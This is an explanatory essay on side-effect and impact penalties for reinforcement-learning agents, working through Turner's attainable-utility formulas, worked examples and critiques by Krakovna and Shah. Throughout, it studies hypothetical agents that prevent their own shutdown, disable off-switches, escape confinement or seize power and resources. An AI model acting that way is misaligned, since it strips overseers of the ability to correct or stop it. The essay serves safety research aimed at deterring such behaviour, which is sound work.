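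Equation 2 can penalize the agent just for collecting reward, because $Q^*_R(s,a)$ includes the immediate reward. For example, suppose a button gives a reward of 1 each time the agent presses it and changes nothing else. With $\gamma=0.9$, pressing it forever is worth 10, and idling for one step and then pressing it forever is worth 9. Equation 2 therefore penalizes each press by $\lambda/9$, although pressing gives the agent no new ability.

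Equation 3 therefore compares only what the agent can obtain afterwards. Write $s_a$ for the state that follows action $a$ and $s_\varnothing$ for the state that follows the no-op, and let

$$\Delta(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\,V^*_R(s_a)-\mathbb{E}\,V^*_R(s_\varnothing).$$

The reward becomes

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{|\Delta(s,a)|}{Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}. \tag{3}$$

The agent now incurs no penalty for pressing the button. Turner credits the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger with pointing out a drawback of this change. Because the formula doesn't penalize reward the agent collects in a single step, it is safe only if collecting $R$ one step at a time is safe.

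Equation 4 changes the denominator:

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{|\Delta(s,a)|}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}. \tag{4}$$

The new denominator is the disadvantage of inaction, which is how much attainable reward the agent gives up by doing nothing for one step. If it is zero, doing nothing is already optimal, and under Turner's rule the agent does nothing.

He had several reasons for the change. With the old denominator, the penalty shrinks as the agent's prospects improve, although the last gains may be the most dangerous. On a scale from 0 to 1, he thought an agent might go from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power from people. A very capable agent's prospects may also barely change. It might expect to escape almost any confinement, so even locking it up would hardly reduce its attainable utility. And if the designers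 plan to shut the agent down in five minutes, it loses almost nothing by idling for one step, so equation 3 gives almost no penalty for preventing the shutdown. Dividing by the disadvantage of inaction makes a small shift count heavily when it is most of what a single step could achieve.

The denominator, the disadvantage of inaction, also grows when an unusually good action is available, so every other gain in attainable utility is penalized less at that moment. An increase of 1 incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ when the disadvantage is 1, but only $\lambda/10$ when it is 10. One reader objected that this rewards an agent for concentrating its gains in particular time steps. Turner answered that the designer can bound $R$ between 0 and 1, and that he expected reasonable plans to achieve at least a fifth of the maximum, which would limit the distortion.

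Equation 5 drops the penalty on losses:

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\Delta(s,a),\,0\big)}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}. \tag{5}$$

The agent already has a reason not to damage its prospects for $R$, since it is trying to obtain $R$. A cautious agent will also often pass up the best plan for $R$, which lowers its attainable utility, and Turner didn't want to discourage this caution. The change also solves another problem. Equations 3 and 4 penalize an agent for collecting a one-off reward, because it then has less left to collect.

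The designer still has to choose the no-op. Turner thought that even a randomly chosen action would work as the point of comparison, as long as it didn't systematically help the agent gain attainable $R$.

### What the agent pays in a simple corridor

A small example shows what these revisions do together. The calculation is not Turner's. An agent stands in a corridor with a single reward of 1 at the far end, and collecting it ends the episode. The environment is deterministic, and the no-op leaves the agent where it is.

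Let $V^*$ be the attainable utility at the agent's current position. One step forward brings the reward one step closer, so attainable utility rises to $V^*/\gamma$. After a no-op it is still $V^*$. The numerator in equation 5 is therefore

$$\frac{V^*}{\gamma}-V^*=\frac{V^*(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}.$$

Idling for a step first would reduce the agent's attainable value from $V^*$ to $\gamma V^*$, so the denominator is $V^*(1-\gamma)$. Dividing the numerator by this gives $1/\gamma$, so the penalty for each step of progress is $\lambda/\gamma$, however far away the reward is.

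With $\gamma=0.9$ and the reward three moves away, $V^*$ is 0.81. A step forward raises it to 0.9, a gain of 0.09, and the disadvantage of inaction is $0.81-0.729=0.081$. The gain is therefore 1.11 times the disadvantage. From ten moves away both numbers are smaller, but their ratio is the same. The last move incurs no penalty, because the episode ends and attainable utility falls to 0.

The table gives the cost of a move under each formula, in multiples of $\lambda$, for $\gamma=0.9$.

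| Formula | A step of progress | The last, rewarded step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equation 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Equation 3 | 0.12 | 1.11 |
| Equation 4 | 1.11 | 10 |
| Equation 5 | 1.11 | 0 |

Removing the immediate reward makes the penalty for finishing ten times as large, because the formula then measures only the loss of the reward. The new denominator in equation 4 multiplies the penalties for finishing and for each step toward it by nine. Equation 5 removes the penalty for finishing but keeps the higher penalty for each step. This is the source of the complaint that the penalty blocks useful work.

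The corridor also suggests that a rise in $V^*_R$ may not reflect a gain in ability. The agent knew from the start how to reach the end, and walking there gave it no new ability. Its attainable utility rose only because the reward was closer and therefore discounted less. The same is true of an optimal agent in any deterministic world, including one whose best plan is to take over the planet, because $V^*_R$ already includes the takeover on the first day. When the no-op is also unrewarded, each unrewarded step along the best plan then incurs a penalty of $\lambda/\gamma$, whether the plan ends in one paperclip or a billion.

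Turner wrote that the penalty is generally no greater than $\lambda$. In the corridor it slightly exceeds $\lambda$, and it can exceed it by much more when the agent must give up some reward now to get more later. Suppose a machine gives the agent a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent leaves it alone. An upgrade stops the machine for one step and then increases its output permanently. With $\gamma=0.9$, an upgrade that raises output by 20% incurs a penalty of $15\lambda$, while one that multiplies output by ten incurs only $1.25\lambda$. The formula divides by the disadvantage of idling, which is close to zero for the smaller upgrade because that upgrade is barely worth making.

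This result, which looks like the opposite of what Turner wanted, changes if both upgrades are available but the agent can make only one. The tenfold upgrade then determines $V^*_R$. Choosing the 20% upgrade gives up the better option, so attainable utility falls and the agent incurs no penalty. The tenfold upgrade still carries a penalty of $1.25\lambda$, so the agent chooses the modest upgrade for any $\lambda$ above about 63.

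So equation 5 favours modest plans most clearly when the agent could do something far more ambitious and the modest plan doesn't lead towards it. Turner had a similar situation in mind, in which the agent could take over the world and the designer wants a strawberry on a plate. When the useful plan is itself the best way to obtain $R$, or starts with the same steps as the ambitious plan, the agent is penalised for useful steps too. Turner left open whether equation 5 would produce the mild behaviour he wanted in rich environments. He tested it in one small grid world, where the agent stopped disabling its off-switch at a lower $\lambda$ than equation 1 required.

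### Lowering the penalty weight safely

Even a good measure of power needs a suitable $\lambda$. Turner planned to start with a high value and lower it slowly, and had found a condition that rules out the sudden jump to unsafe behaviour that Lindner and colleagues describe.

Each plan has a value from 0 to 1, with inaction at 0, and a plan's impact is its total penalty before multiplication by $\lambda$. Suppose a reasonable plan has a value of 0.3 and an impact of 1, and every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least 10. The reasonable plan beats inaction once $\lambda$ falls below 0.3. A catastrophic plan has a value of at most 1, so it can't beat inaction until $\lambda$ falls below 0.1. A designer who lowers $\lambda$ gradually will see the reasonable plan first and can stop there.

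This safety margin is relative, so the designer still has to choose a safe starting point and small enough steps. Turner suggested basing both on a trivial action, such as making a single paperclip. The condition also assumes that the formula assigns catastrophic plans several times the impact of reasonable ones. The machine example easily meets this requirement when both upgrades are available, because the modest upgrade has no impact. In the corridor, no useful plan has less impact than walking all the way to the reward, so the designer gets either the full walk or nothing.

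### The upper bound and the room beneath it

An agent under this penalty maximizes $R_{\text{AUP}}$ rather than $R$. Turner considered the objection that the agent might keep $V^*_R$ steady while greatly improving its prospects for $R_{\text{AUP}}$, and gain power that way. He answered that

$$V^*_R(s)\;\ge\;V^*_{R_{\text{AUP}}}(s)\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

The penalty is never negative, so any policy earns at least as much $R$ as $R_{\text{AUP}}$. This includes the best policy for $R_{\text{AUP}}$, so $V^*_R$, the most $R$ that any policy can earn, is at least as high as the most $R_{\text{AUP}}$ that any policy can earn. If the designer, who knows $R$, keeps $V^*_R$ low, the agent's optimal value for its actual objective, $R_{\text{AUP}}$, is also low.

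The inequality limits the agent's prospects under $R_{\text{AUP}}$, but they can still rise towards that limit. Turner noted this in a footnote and didn't think it was a big problem. In the corridor, with the reward three moves away, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.3$, $V^*_R$ is 0.81. The penalty is 0.33 on each of the first two moves, which comes to 0.63 after discounting and leaves the agent with 0.18. If the agent found a way to avoid the penalties, its prospects under $R_{\text{AUP}}$ could more than quadruple without any change in $V^*_R$.

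A higher $\lambda$ can widen this gap and so strengthen the agent's incentive to reduce penalties by means other than restraint. In another footnote, Turner named a related incentive as one of the main remaining problems. The agent benefits from smoothing out fluctuations in its attainable utility and from committing itself to permanent inaction as soon as possible.

Turner also acknowledged a problem that he credited to Stuart Armstrong, who had spent years looking for flaws in impact measures, and to a commenter named Ofer. The penalty counts only the agent's own departures from the no-op, so it can miss effects that the agent produces through other systems. Turner agreed that none of his revisions had fixed this, though he expected that a better design choice might.

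He was more confident in the idea than in a formula for it. Assuming the conjecture is true, he gave an 85% chance that an agent which truly followed the idea would avoid catastrophe. He gave a 65% chance that, for superhuman agents, penalizing gains in the agent's own attainable utility is better than penalizing gains for other goals, and only a 25% chance that any simple formula prevents catastrophe. He later changed his mind about the 65% claim, writing that penalizing the average gain across many goals leads to more sensible incentives. He rejected equation 5 as a way to penalize an agent for becoming more able to pursue its own goal, but thought there might still be a good way to do so.

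## The case for modelling what people want

The sampled-goals and own-reward penalties both measure what the agent can achieve, but the designer cares about what people can achieve. A robot that doesn't eat loses nothing when it leaves peanut traces in a kitchen, but a cook with a peanut allergy can no longer work there. If a side effect is harmful because it leaves people less able to get what they want, the designer could measure that ability directly, even with a rough model of people's goals. Side effects that everyone likes would then incur no penalty, and Amodei and colleagues observed in 2016 that there is no need to avoid them.

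### Adding other people's prospects to the reward

Researchers at the University of Toronto developed this idea in *Be Considerate*. In the basic setup, one agent acts until it reaches a final state. Other agents, who may be people, then act in the same environment in fixed ways that the first agent can't control. The first agent doesn't know exactly what they want, so it uses a finite set $\mathcal V$ of possible value functions and a probability $P(V)$ for each. $V(s')$ is the discounted reward that the others can expect to collect after the first agent stops in state $s'$.

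Until the final state, the agent receives its primary reward multiplied by a weight $\alpha_1$. On the step that reaches a final state $s'$, it receives

$$\alpha_1 R(s,a)+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V\in\mathcal V}P(V)\,V(s').$$

The Toronto researchers call $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ "caring coefficients". With $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=0$, the agent ignores everyone else. The set $\mathcal V$ can hold one value function per person, or several guesses about the same person. Without discounting and before a baseline is added, the future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues is the special case in which every value function belongs to the agent itself.

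The formula also rewards the agent for helping people, which a side-effect penalty normally doesn't do. The researchers therefore tried replacing $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'),V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The agent then loses reward if it leaves someone worse off than at the start, but gains nothing by leaving them better off. Another variant replaces the average with the lowest value in the set, to protect whoever would be worst off.

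They compared these versions in a grid world where six agents, each with its own entrance, want to play with the same doll. Under the average version, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst-case version, it minimizes the doll's distance to the agent furthest away. Under the capped version, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving the doll would inconvenience one of the six. An agent that considers only its own future tasks leaves the doll at its own entrance.

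### What the weights do

In another experiment, two agents work at the same time, and each needs the only key to a factory. The first agent receives its own reward plus $\alpha_2$ times the second agent's reward, and its best behaviour depends on $\alpha_2$.

| First agent's behaviour | Its own reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
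| Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the second agent go first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the second's by 8, so the first agent does this only when $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1. A very small weight is therefore enough to prevent the serious harm, while a weight above 1 only shifts the inconvenience from the second agent to the first.

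Large weights can also harm third parties. In a different grid world, the shortest path to an exit crosses Alice's garden, and she loses 20 reward whenever someone walks through it. With a weight of 1 on Alice's reward, the agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 reward to build a fence, which forces a third agent, Bob, to take the longer path. The agent builds the fence only at the higher weight because stopping Bob from crossing once is then worth 200 to it, rather than 20.

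Choosing these weights requires judging whose goals count and how much. The researchers note that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, and that it is difficult to set the weights to correct for this. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving larger weights to people with worse prospects, or using a voting method to combine the value functions within a group.

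### A test in a shared kitchen

The clearest evidence for modelling other people comes from an experiment in which two agents use a kitchen in turn. The Toronto researchers compared an ordinary agent, an agent that considers its own ability to do the next task, and an agent that considers the next agent's ability, with both weights set to 1. Each table cell gives the extra steps for the first agent, then for the next one, compared with doing their tasks from the starting state without regard for others.

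| Scenario | Ordinary agent | Considers its own ability | Considers the next agent's ability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Salad | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad scenario, both modified agents close the fridge so that the remaining food doesn't spoil. The two agents who use the kitchen have the same abilities in this scenario, so it doesn't matter whose abilities the formula uses. In the peanut scenario, the next agent has an allergy and the first doesn't. Cleaning takes one step and would be enough for the first agent, but the next agent can use the kitchen only if it is disinfected, which takes two steps. In the salt scenario, the tall first agent may put the salt on a top shelf that the shorter next agent takes longer to reach. In the last scenario, both modified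 agents preheat the oven for someone else's cookies.

However, the first agent in this test knew the next agent's value function exactly. The result shows how useful a correct model is, but not how a designer would get one. *Be Considerate* warns that an inaccurate distribution could make the agent fail to accommodate people or even harm them. The 2021 version suggests getting the distribution from observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but doesn't try any of them.

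The timing of the extra term can also cause a problem. The term applies only when the agent finishes, so if people's prospects are negative, the agent can avoid the penalty by never finishing. The researchers prove that this won't happen if there is no discounting, the agent can always finish, and every step has a negative reward, because an endless run would then accumulate infinite negative reward. They don't claim that the result holds in general.

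### Models that need less information

A designer may know what people need to be able to do without knowing how much they value it. In a second formula, the Toronto researchers replaced value functions with the states from which other agents can begin a task. They tested it with a mail room and a key that the first agent can leave in any of three places. Two of the five other agents can reach the nearest place, four the next, and all five the furthest. With $\alpha_1=1$, the first agent chose the nearest place when $\alpha_2$ was 1, the next when it was 5, and the furthest when it was 25.

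*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines harmful side effects by what other agents can still do, but for software that plans with explicit symbolic rules. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the reinforcement-learning approach to some effects on what others know or believe.

Another shortcut is to assume other agents resemble the first one. The method in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) estimates another agent's reward by calculating what the first agent would receive if the two swapped places. This works only to the extent that both want the same things, so it would miss the peanut allergy.

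Du and colleagues (2020) rewarded an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment, a measure of how much control the person has over what happens next. This doesn't require modelling the person's goals. According to *Be Considerate*, it sometimes worked better than inferring the person's goal and helping with it. But the measure may also count control over things nobody wants to control, the same problem that random goals have with dust and air molecules.

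### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

A room may contain information about what its owner wants. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the middle of the room. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so the robot can infer that she has probably been avoiding it.

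This evidence is stronger the more chances Alice had to break the vase. Suppose she would break it on 30% of her walks if she didn't care about it, and on 1% if she did. After one walk, an intact vase is 1.4 times as likely if she cares as if she doesn't (0.99 against 0.7). After ten walks, it is about 32 times as likely (0.90 against 0.028).

Shah and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It describes each state by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them with weights $\theta$. It also assumes that she usually takes the better action, but acts almost randomly when the options are about equally good. For any $\theta$, the algorithm can then calculate the probability that Alice's behaviour would have produced the state $s_0$ in which the robot finds the room:

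$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{pasts ending in }s_0}p(\text{past}\mid\theta).$$

It adjusts $\theta$ to make this probability high, while a prior discourages extreme weights. The robot then maximizes the inferred reward plus a multiple of its primary reward, so the inferred reward serves as a side-effect penalty.

In small grid worlds, this inference method and relative reachability both protected a vase and a toy train. They differed when people would want the side effect. In one world, the train stops after ten steps without a new battery, nobody replaces used batteries, and the primary reward depends only on the door. Relative reachability penalizes using up a battery, so the robot let the train stop. With the inference method, the robot found one battery missing and the train still running, inferred that Alice wanted it to run, and delivered the other battery. It also inferred that she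 disliked batteries, because that explanation fitted the state of the room almost equally well.

The inference method failed when the vase was far from Alice's usual route. She would never have broken the vase, whether or not she cared about it, so the robot gave it almost no weight and broke it. Relative reachability protected this vase, but the inference method did so only when the robot was uncertain where Alice had started, because the robot then considered routes on which she could have broken it.

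Preferences that people didn't have to act on are also hard to infer. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so the method would not discover this preference. Shah and colleagues think this matters little for household robots but may matter for more capable systems. In their experiments, they also gave the robot a complete model of how the environment works and a handwritten list of features. The robot learned how Alice felt about broken vases, but the designer had already put broken vases on that list.

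Krakovna has described the inferred reward as effectively an impact measure, her term for a side-effect penalty. It depends on what Alice wants, so it isn't neutral about values, but Alice doesn't have to answer questions or demonstrate anything. Krakovna's main requirement is that a penalty be easier to design than a full account of human values, and she thinks this one plausibly meets it. The robot can learn what Alice has taken care to leave intact without knowing everything she wants.

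### Can a penalty ignore human values?

In 2018 Turner argued that a side-effect penalty should be value-neutral, meaning it should contain no information about human goals. Designers need a penalty most if they fail to teach an agent human values, and a penalty that relies on the same kind of learning may fail at the same time. He also argued that a penalty which reliably separated good changes from bad ones would be as hard to build as an agent with the right values, since designers could reverse the penalty's sign and have an agent maximize the result. In 2020 he withdrew his endorsement of the list of requirements that included neutrality, though the worry about a shared failure doesn't depend on the other requirements.

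Rohin Shah doubted that a neutral penalty could prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work. A large enough penalty achieves safety and neutrality by making the agent do nothing. A designer who wants useful work has to permit some changes, and Shah argued that choosing which ones requires knowledge of human values. He had no proof, and Turner replied that researchers had wrongly dismissed other problems with these penalties as unsolvable.

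Shah illustrated their disagreement with an example in which people value their superiority at the board game Go above almost everything else. A program that beat them would be a catastrophe that a neutral penalty couldn't detect. Turner answered that people could switch the program off and go back to winning, and that human goals are rarely the kind that one event can ruin forever. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, suggested that an exception might be the goal of never causing extreme suffering. Turner thought that even after some had occurred, people would want as little suffering as possible rather than give up on the world.

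Turner also thought that a neutral penalty could reflect people's wishes indirectly. If people would switch the agent off for an action they dislike, that action changes the agent's future prospects and so incurs a penalty. Shah agreed that this helps, but pointed out that a penalty becomes less neutral the more it depends on people's approval.

Krakovna agreed with Shah in her AXRP interview, saying that a penalty probably can't be both value-neutral and useful. She cited Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but people might if it is special. As with the grandmother's jar, telling the two cases apart requires information about people's preferences. Krakovna had reservations about the example, but didn't think neutrality was very important. A designer can include preferences in the way the penalty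 represents the world, or in the weights it gives to different options.

Neutrality is least of a drawback when the danger is an agent taking power, because that harms people almost regardless of their goals, whereas the bucket matters only to someone who values its contents.

### Why keep a penalty if the agent has a model of people?

Krakovna herself raised the objection that if designers must learn human preferences to build the penalty, this may be no easier than learning human values in general, and an agent with a good enough model could simply maximize what people want. She tentatively answered on AXRP that a separate penalty would be easier to interpret. Designers could see which part of the reward is meant to limit the agent's impact, even if they had used human preferences to learn that part.

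A penalty can also make use of a model that is too vague to act on. If the robot thinks Alice is equally likely to want her fence red or blue, it should keep both tins of paint, even though it doesn't know which colour to use. This argument favours the capped formula in *Be Considerate*, which gives the agent no reward for improving on the starting state. Under the uncapped average, a large $\alpha_2$ makes the agent act on its guesses about what people want, so errors in the model can lead it to make harmful changes as well as overlook them.

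Turner's worry about shared failure still applies to a rough model of what people want, but it is less serious if the penalty and the primary reward come from different sources. In the room with the purple door, the designer's instructions left out the vase, but the state of the room supplied the missing information. When the vase was away from Alice's route, neither source had information about it, so giving the inferred reward more weight would not have saved the vase.

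## Does limiting the agent's own prospects protect the designer's?

Victoria Krakovna objected to using the primary reward in the penalty. In Turner's own account, an event has an impact on people if it changes their ability to get what they want, so a penalty on impact should depend on changes in attainable true reward. The primary reward usually isn't a good approximation of the true reward. If it were, she pointed out, the designer wouldn't need a side-effect penalty. She thought random auxiliary rewards would do better, because a range of them has a decent chance of covering the outcomes that matter to people.

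Turner replied that this misread the penalty's purpose. An agent does not help people by keeping its own ability to do what they want, because people need to keep that ability themselves. The own-reward penalty is meant to protect people's ability by discouraging the agent from gaining power.

Rohin Shah thought Krakovna's objection contained a further point, whether or not she had intended it, and he set it out in four steps.

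1. An event has an impact on someone if it changes that person's attainable utility.
2. A designer who wants to prevent catastrophe by limiting impact must therefore penalize the agent for changing people's attainable utility.
3. The agent's reward differs from what people want, since otherwise there would be no problem to solve.
4. People need to stay able to pursue their goals, but the penalty limits the agent's pursuit of its own. Why should limiting the agent's pursuit protect people's?

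Shah also suggested a possible answer, that the agent's power might affect both quantities. If the agent has little power, people can pursue their goals about as well as they could without it, and a penalty on attainable $R$ might keep that power low.

### The assumption behind the penalty

Let $\Delta_H$ be the change in people's attainable true reward that an action causes, compared with doing nothing, and let $\Delta_R$ be the change in the agent's attainable $R$. The penalty depends only on $\Delta_R$. It can discourage large harms only if

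$$\Delta_H \text{ is very negative} \;\Rightarrow\; \Delta_R > 0.$$

Turner argues that anything that badly damages people's prospects must also improve the agent's. In this argument, catastrophes happen because agents gain power, and gaining power makes an agent better able to obtain $R$.

His two critics doubted different parts of that argument. Shah agreed that keeping the agent's power low would probably work, but he didn't believe that limiting attainable $R$ would keep it low unless the penalty was so heavy that the agent did nothing. Krakovna was not convinced that catastrophes require the agent to gain power.

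The table lists the ways the agent's and the designer's prospects can change when an action leaves people worse off, and includes one harmless case. The last column gives the result under equation 5, the version that penalizes only gains in attainable $R$.

| Agent's prospects for $R$ | People's prospects | Example | Equation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Fall | The agent seizes a town's steel | Penalty |
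| Rise | Rise | The agent repairs a tool that it shares with people | Penalty, although the repair harms nobody |
| Unchanged | Fall | The agent breaks a vase that $R$ ignores | No penalty |
| Fall | Fall | The agent burns the last of a shared fuel supply | No penalty |

Turner designed the penalty to deter the seizure of the steel, but it penalizes the repair just as much if both help the agent equally. Suppose that stealing a neighbour's lathe and mending a shared one would each raise attainable $R$ from 10.8 to 12, with no immediate reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty is $1.11\lambda$ in both cases, because the formula doesn't include the neighbour's loss.

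Equations 3 and 4 would penalize the agent for using up the fuel. Turner dropped the penalty on losses in equation 5 because the agent already has an incentive to protect its prospects for $R$. This incentive fails if causing the damage earns enough reward. If burning all the fuel at once earns a reward of 5 and rationing it would earn 4, the agent burns it all without penalty, leaving no fuel for the people who needed it for heating.

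### A vase between the agent and its goal

In some layouts, equation 5 not only fails to penalize the damage but gives the agent an extra reason to cause it. The following calculation, which is not from Turner or his critics, applies his formula to a very small room.

The agent's goal is two cells away, and a vase stands in the cell between them. $R$ gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the goal, which ends the episode, and does not depend on the vase. The agent can reach the goal in two moves by walking straight through and breaking the vase, or in four by going around it. As before, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the no-op leaves the agent where it is.

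On the straight route, the reward comes with the second move, so it is worth 0.9 at the start. The first move brings the agent one cell closer and costs $\lambda/\gamma$, or $1.11\lambda$, like any step of progress in the corridor example. The second move ends the episode and costs nothing. The total is

$$0.9 - 1.11\lambda.$$

On the way around, the reward comes with the fourth move and is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The first move takes the agent one cell further from the goal. Its attainable $R$ falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and equation 5 ignores the fall. The second and third moves each bring the agent one cell closer and cost $1.11\lambda$ at the time, which comes to $\lambda$ and $0.9\lambda$ after discounting. The last move costs nothing. The total is

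$$0.729 - 1.9\lambda.$$

Without the penalty, breaking the vase is better for the agent by 0.171. With the penalty, this advantage grows to $0.171 + 0.79\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ makes the agent prefer breaking the vase more strongly. To avoid the vase, the agent has to give up a cell of progress and then regain it. Equation 5 gives the agent no credit for the loss but penalizes it for regaining the cell.

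Turner's plan of starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it doesn't help here. Above 0.81, neither route is worth taking and the agent stands still. Between 0.38 and 0.81, only the route through the vase is worth taking. Below 0.38, both are worth taking, but the agent still prefers to break the vase. So as the designer lowers $\lambda$, the agent first completes the task by breaking the vase, and no value of $\lambda$ makes it walk around.

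The penalty can instead use an auxiliary reward that depends on the vase, in place of $R$. The agent receives 2 for every step that ends with the vase intact and 1 for every step that ends with it broken, and these rewards continue after it reaches its goal. Its attainable auxiliary reward is then 20 while the vase is intact and 10 once it is broken. Under the ordinary AUP formula, the move that breaks the vase has a penalty of $\lambda \times 10/20 = 0.5\lambda$, and every other move has a penalty of zero.

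| $\lambda$ | Equation 5, through the vase | Equation 5, around it | Vase reward, through the vase | Vase reward, around it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | −0.22 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 1 | −0.21 | −1.17 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With the vase reward, the agent walks around the vase as soon as $\lambda$ exceeds 0.34. The designer doesn't need to know how much the vase is worth. If the auxiliary reward gave only 1.1 for an intact vase and 1 for a broken one, the agent would still switch to the safe route, at a $\lambda$ of about 1.9. A high $\lambda$ does no harm in this room because the safe route incurs no penalty. But the designer still has to choose an auxiliary reward that depends on the vase, or sample enough auxiliary rewards that some of them do.

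The vase could be anything that $R$ ignores, and the detour could be any precaution that lowers attainable $R$. Other precautions only take time. Suppose the agent could spend one step sliding the vase out of the way without moving itself. Attainable $R$ wouldn't change, so there would be no extra penalty, but the delay would multiply the agent's total by 0.9. The agent would still skip this precaution whenever the task was worth doing, with or without the penalty.

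Krakovna had made the general point without the arithmetic. A designer can easily make a penalty with random auxiliary rewards avoid side effects by penalizing decreases in how much of those rewards the agent can attain. She argued that a penalty based on the agent's own reward can't avoid side effects even in principle, and she considered avoiding them an essential part of a side-effect penalty's purpose.

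### Catastrophes that bring the agent no power

Turner could accept all of this and answer that a broken vase is not a catastrophe. He thought a very capable agent would leave vases alone as long as people could still punish it. He argued that if a designer can't prevent such an agent from seeking power, the designer can't prevent smaller side effects either.

Krakovna replied that the same gap could matter at a much larger scale. She argued that an event such as a laboratory accident can be disastrous for people without making the agent better able to obtain its reward. She added that accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change, which people already fear, could happen without anyone taking over the world. A highly capable system might cause something comparable without first gaining control of anything.

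The catastrophic convergence conjecture allows for exceptions of this kind, so one example doesn't refute it. The disagreement is over how common they are. Turner expected them to be rare because an agent without malicious goals has little incentive to hurt people except to gain power. But such an agent may also have no incentive to prevent accidents. In the room with the vase, the agent gained nothing from the breakage itself, and broke the vase only because being careful would have taken longer.

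Turner's appeal to punishment partly fills this gap. If people can still switch the agent off, an agent that foresees their reaction to careless behaviour has a reason to take care. This protects against harm that people notice and can trace to the agent before it becomes irreversible, but much less against a single accident that does all its damage at once.

Krakovna expected the own-reward penalty to do badly in SafeLife, a set of puzzle worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. Turner agreed, because the conjecture concerns agents that act among other agents in a rich world, and people can affect a SafeLife level only through the agent.

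Krakovna wasn't satisfied with this restriction. Suppose someone cares only about the green patterns in a level, and the agent destroys all of them and nobody can make new ones. That person has lost everything they wanted from the level, even though the agent wasn't seeking power. Turner answered that the conjecture wasn't relevant to such an environment. He said that where to draw the boundary was a great question, and left it open.

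The missing boundary is a practical problem for designers. A cleaning robot shares the world with many other agents, but while its owners are away, it may be the only one that can act inside the house. If the house counts as part of the larger world, the owners can act for themselves when they get home, and Turner's argument applies. If the house counts as something like a SafeLife level, the penalty is unsuitable. The answer may differ between objects, because the owners can replace most of what the robot might break, but not all of it.

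### Whether one reward can measure power

Shah's main doubt was about how power is measured. He liked the original AUP because auxiliary rewards give a good proxy for power. An agent optimizing $R$ isn't following the best plan for any auxiliary reward, so its prospects for those rewards change as it acts. If it gains resources, its prospects improve for many goals at once. Shah thought this measure differs from the ordinary idea of power only in very strange circumstances, or when an agent deliberately looks for ways around it.

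Shah thought that most of this benefit disappears when $R$ is the only reward left in the penalty. As in the corridor, a perfect planner's attainable $R$ in a deterministic world already includes its whole plan, so only the comparison with a less sensible action, such as idling for a step, remains. He expected the effect of that comparison to vary a great deal between environments.

Turner's own formal definition of power supports Shah on this point. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper that Shah co-wrote, define the power of a state $s$ as

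$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front keeps the number finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose $\mathcal D$ gives every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent stays forever, has a power of 1/2, the average of one such reward. If the agent can choose between staying where it is and moving permanently to one other state, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

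This result depends on averaging over many rewards. Turner and colleagues point out that the measure is sensitive to $\mathcal D$, and that it can assign the most power to the dead end if $\mathcal D$ contains only one reward function. This would happen with a reward of 1 for being switched off and 0 otherwise. The own-reward penalty measures power with all the probability on $R$, so if $R$ rewarded an agent for being switched off, equation 5 would penalize it for walking towards its off-switch.

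Turner wanted to remove the agent's motive for gaining power. That motive comes from $R$, so he didn't need $R$ to measure power in general, and the example is less damaging to him than it looks. He also appealed to a more intuitive notion of power, as the opportunities that someone of roughly human intelligence could notice and use. In this sense, an agent that acquires a fortune gains power even if it foresaw the fortune from the beginning.

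Shah replied that a penalty on power as people perceive it needs some knowledge of people, just as an instruction to be nice or to respect human autonomy would. Power may be easier to define without mentioning humans, but Shah's objection to the definition applies again once the designer has defined it that way. Turner later clarified that he was defending only the idea of an agent that doesn't gain power. He thought that the idea being correct should make people only slightly more confident that a formula would work for a superhuman agent.

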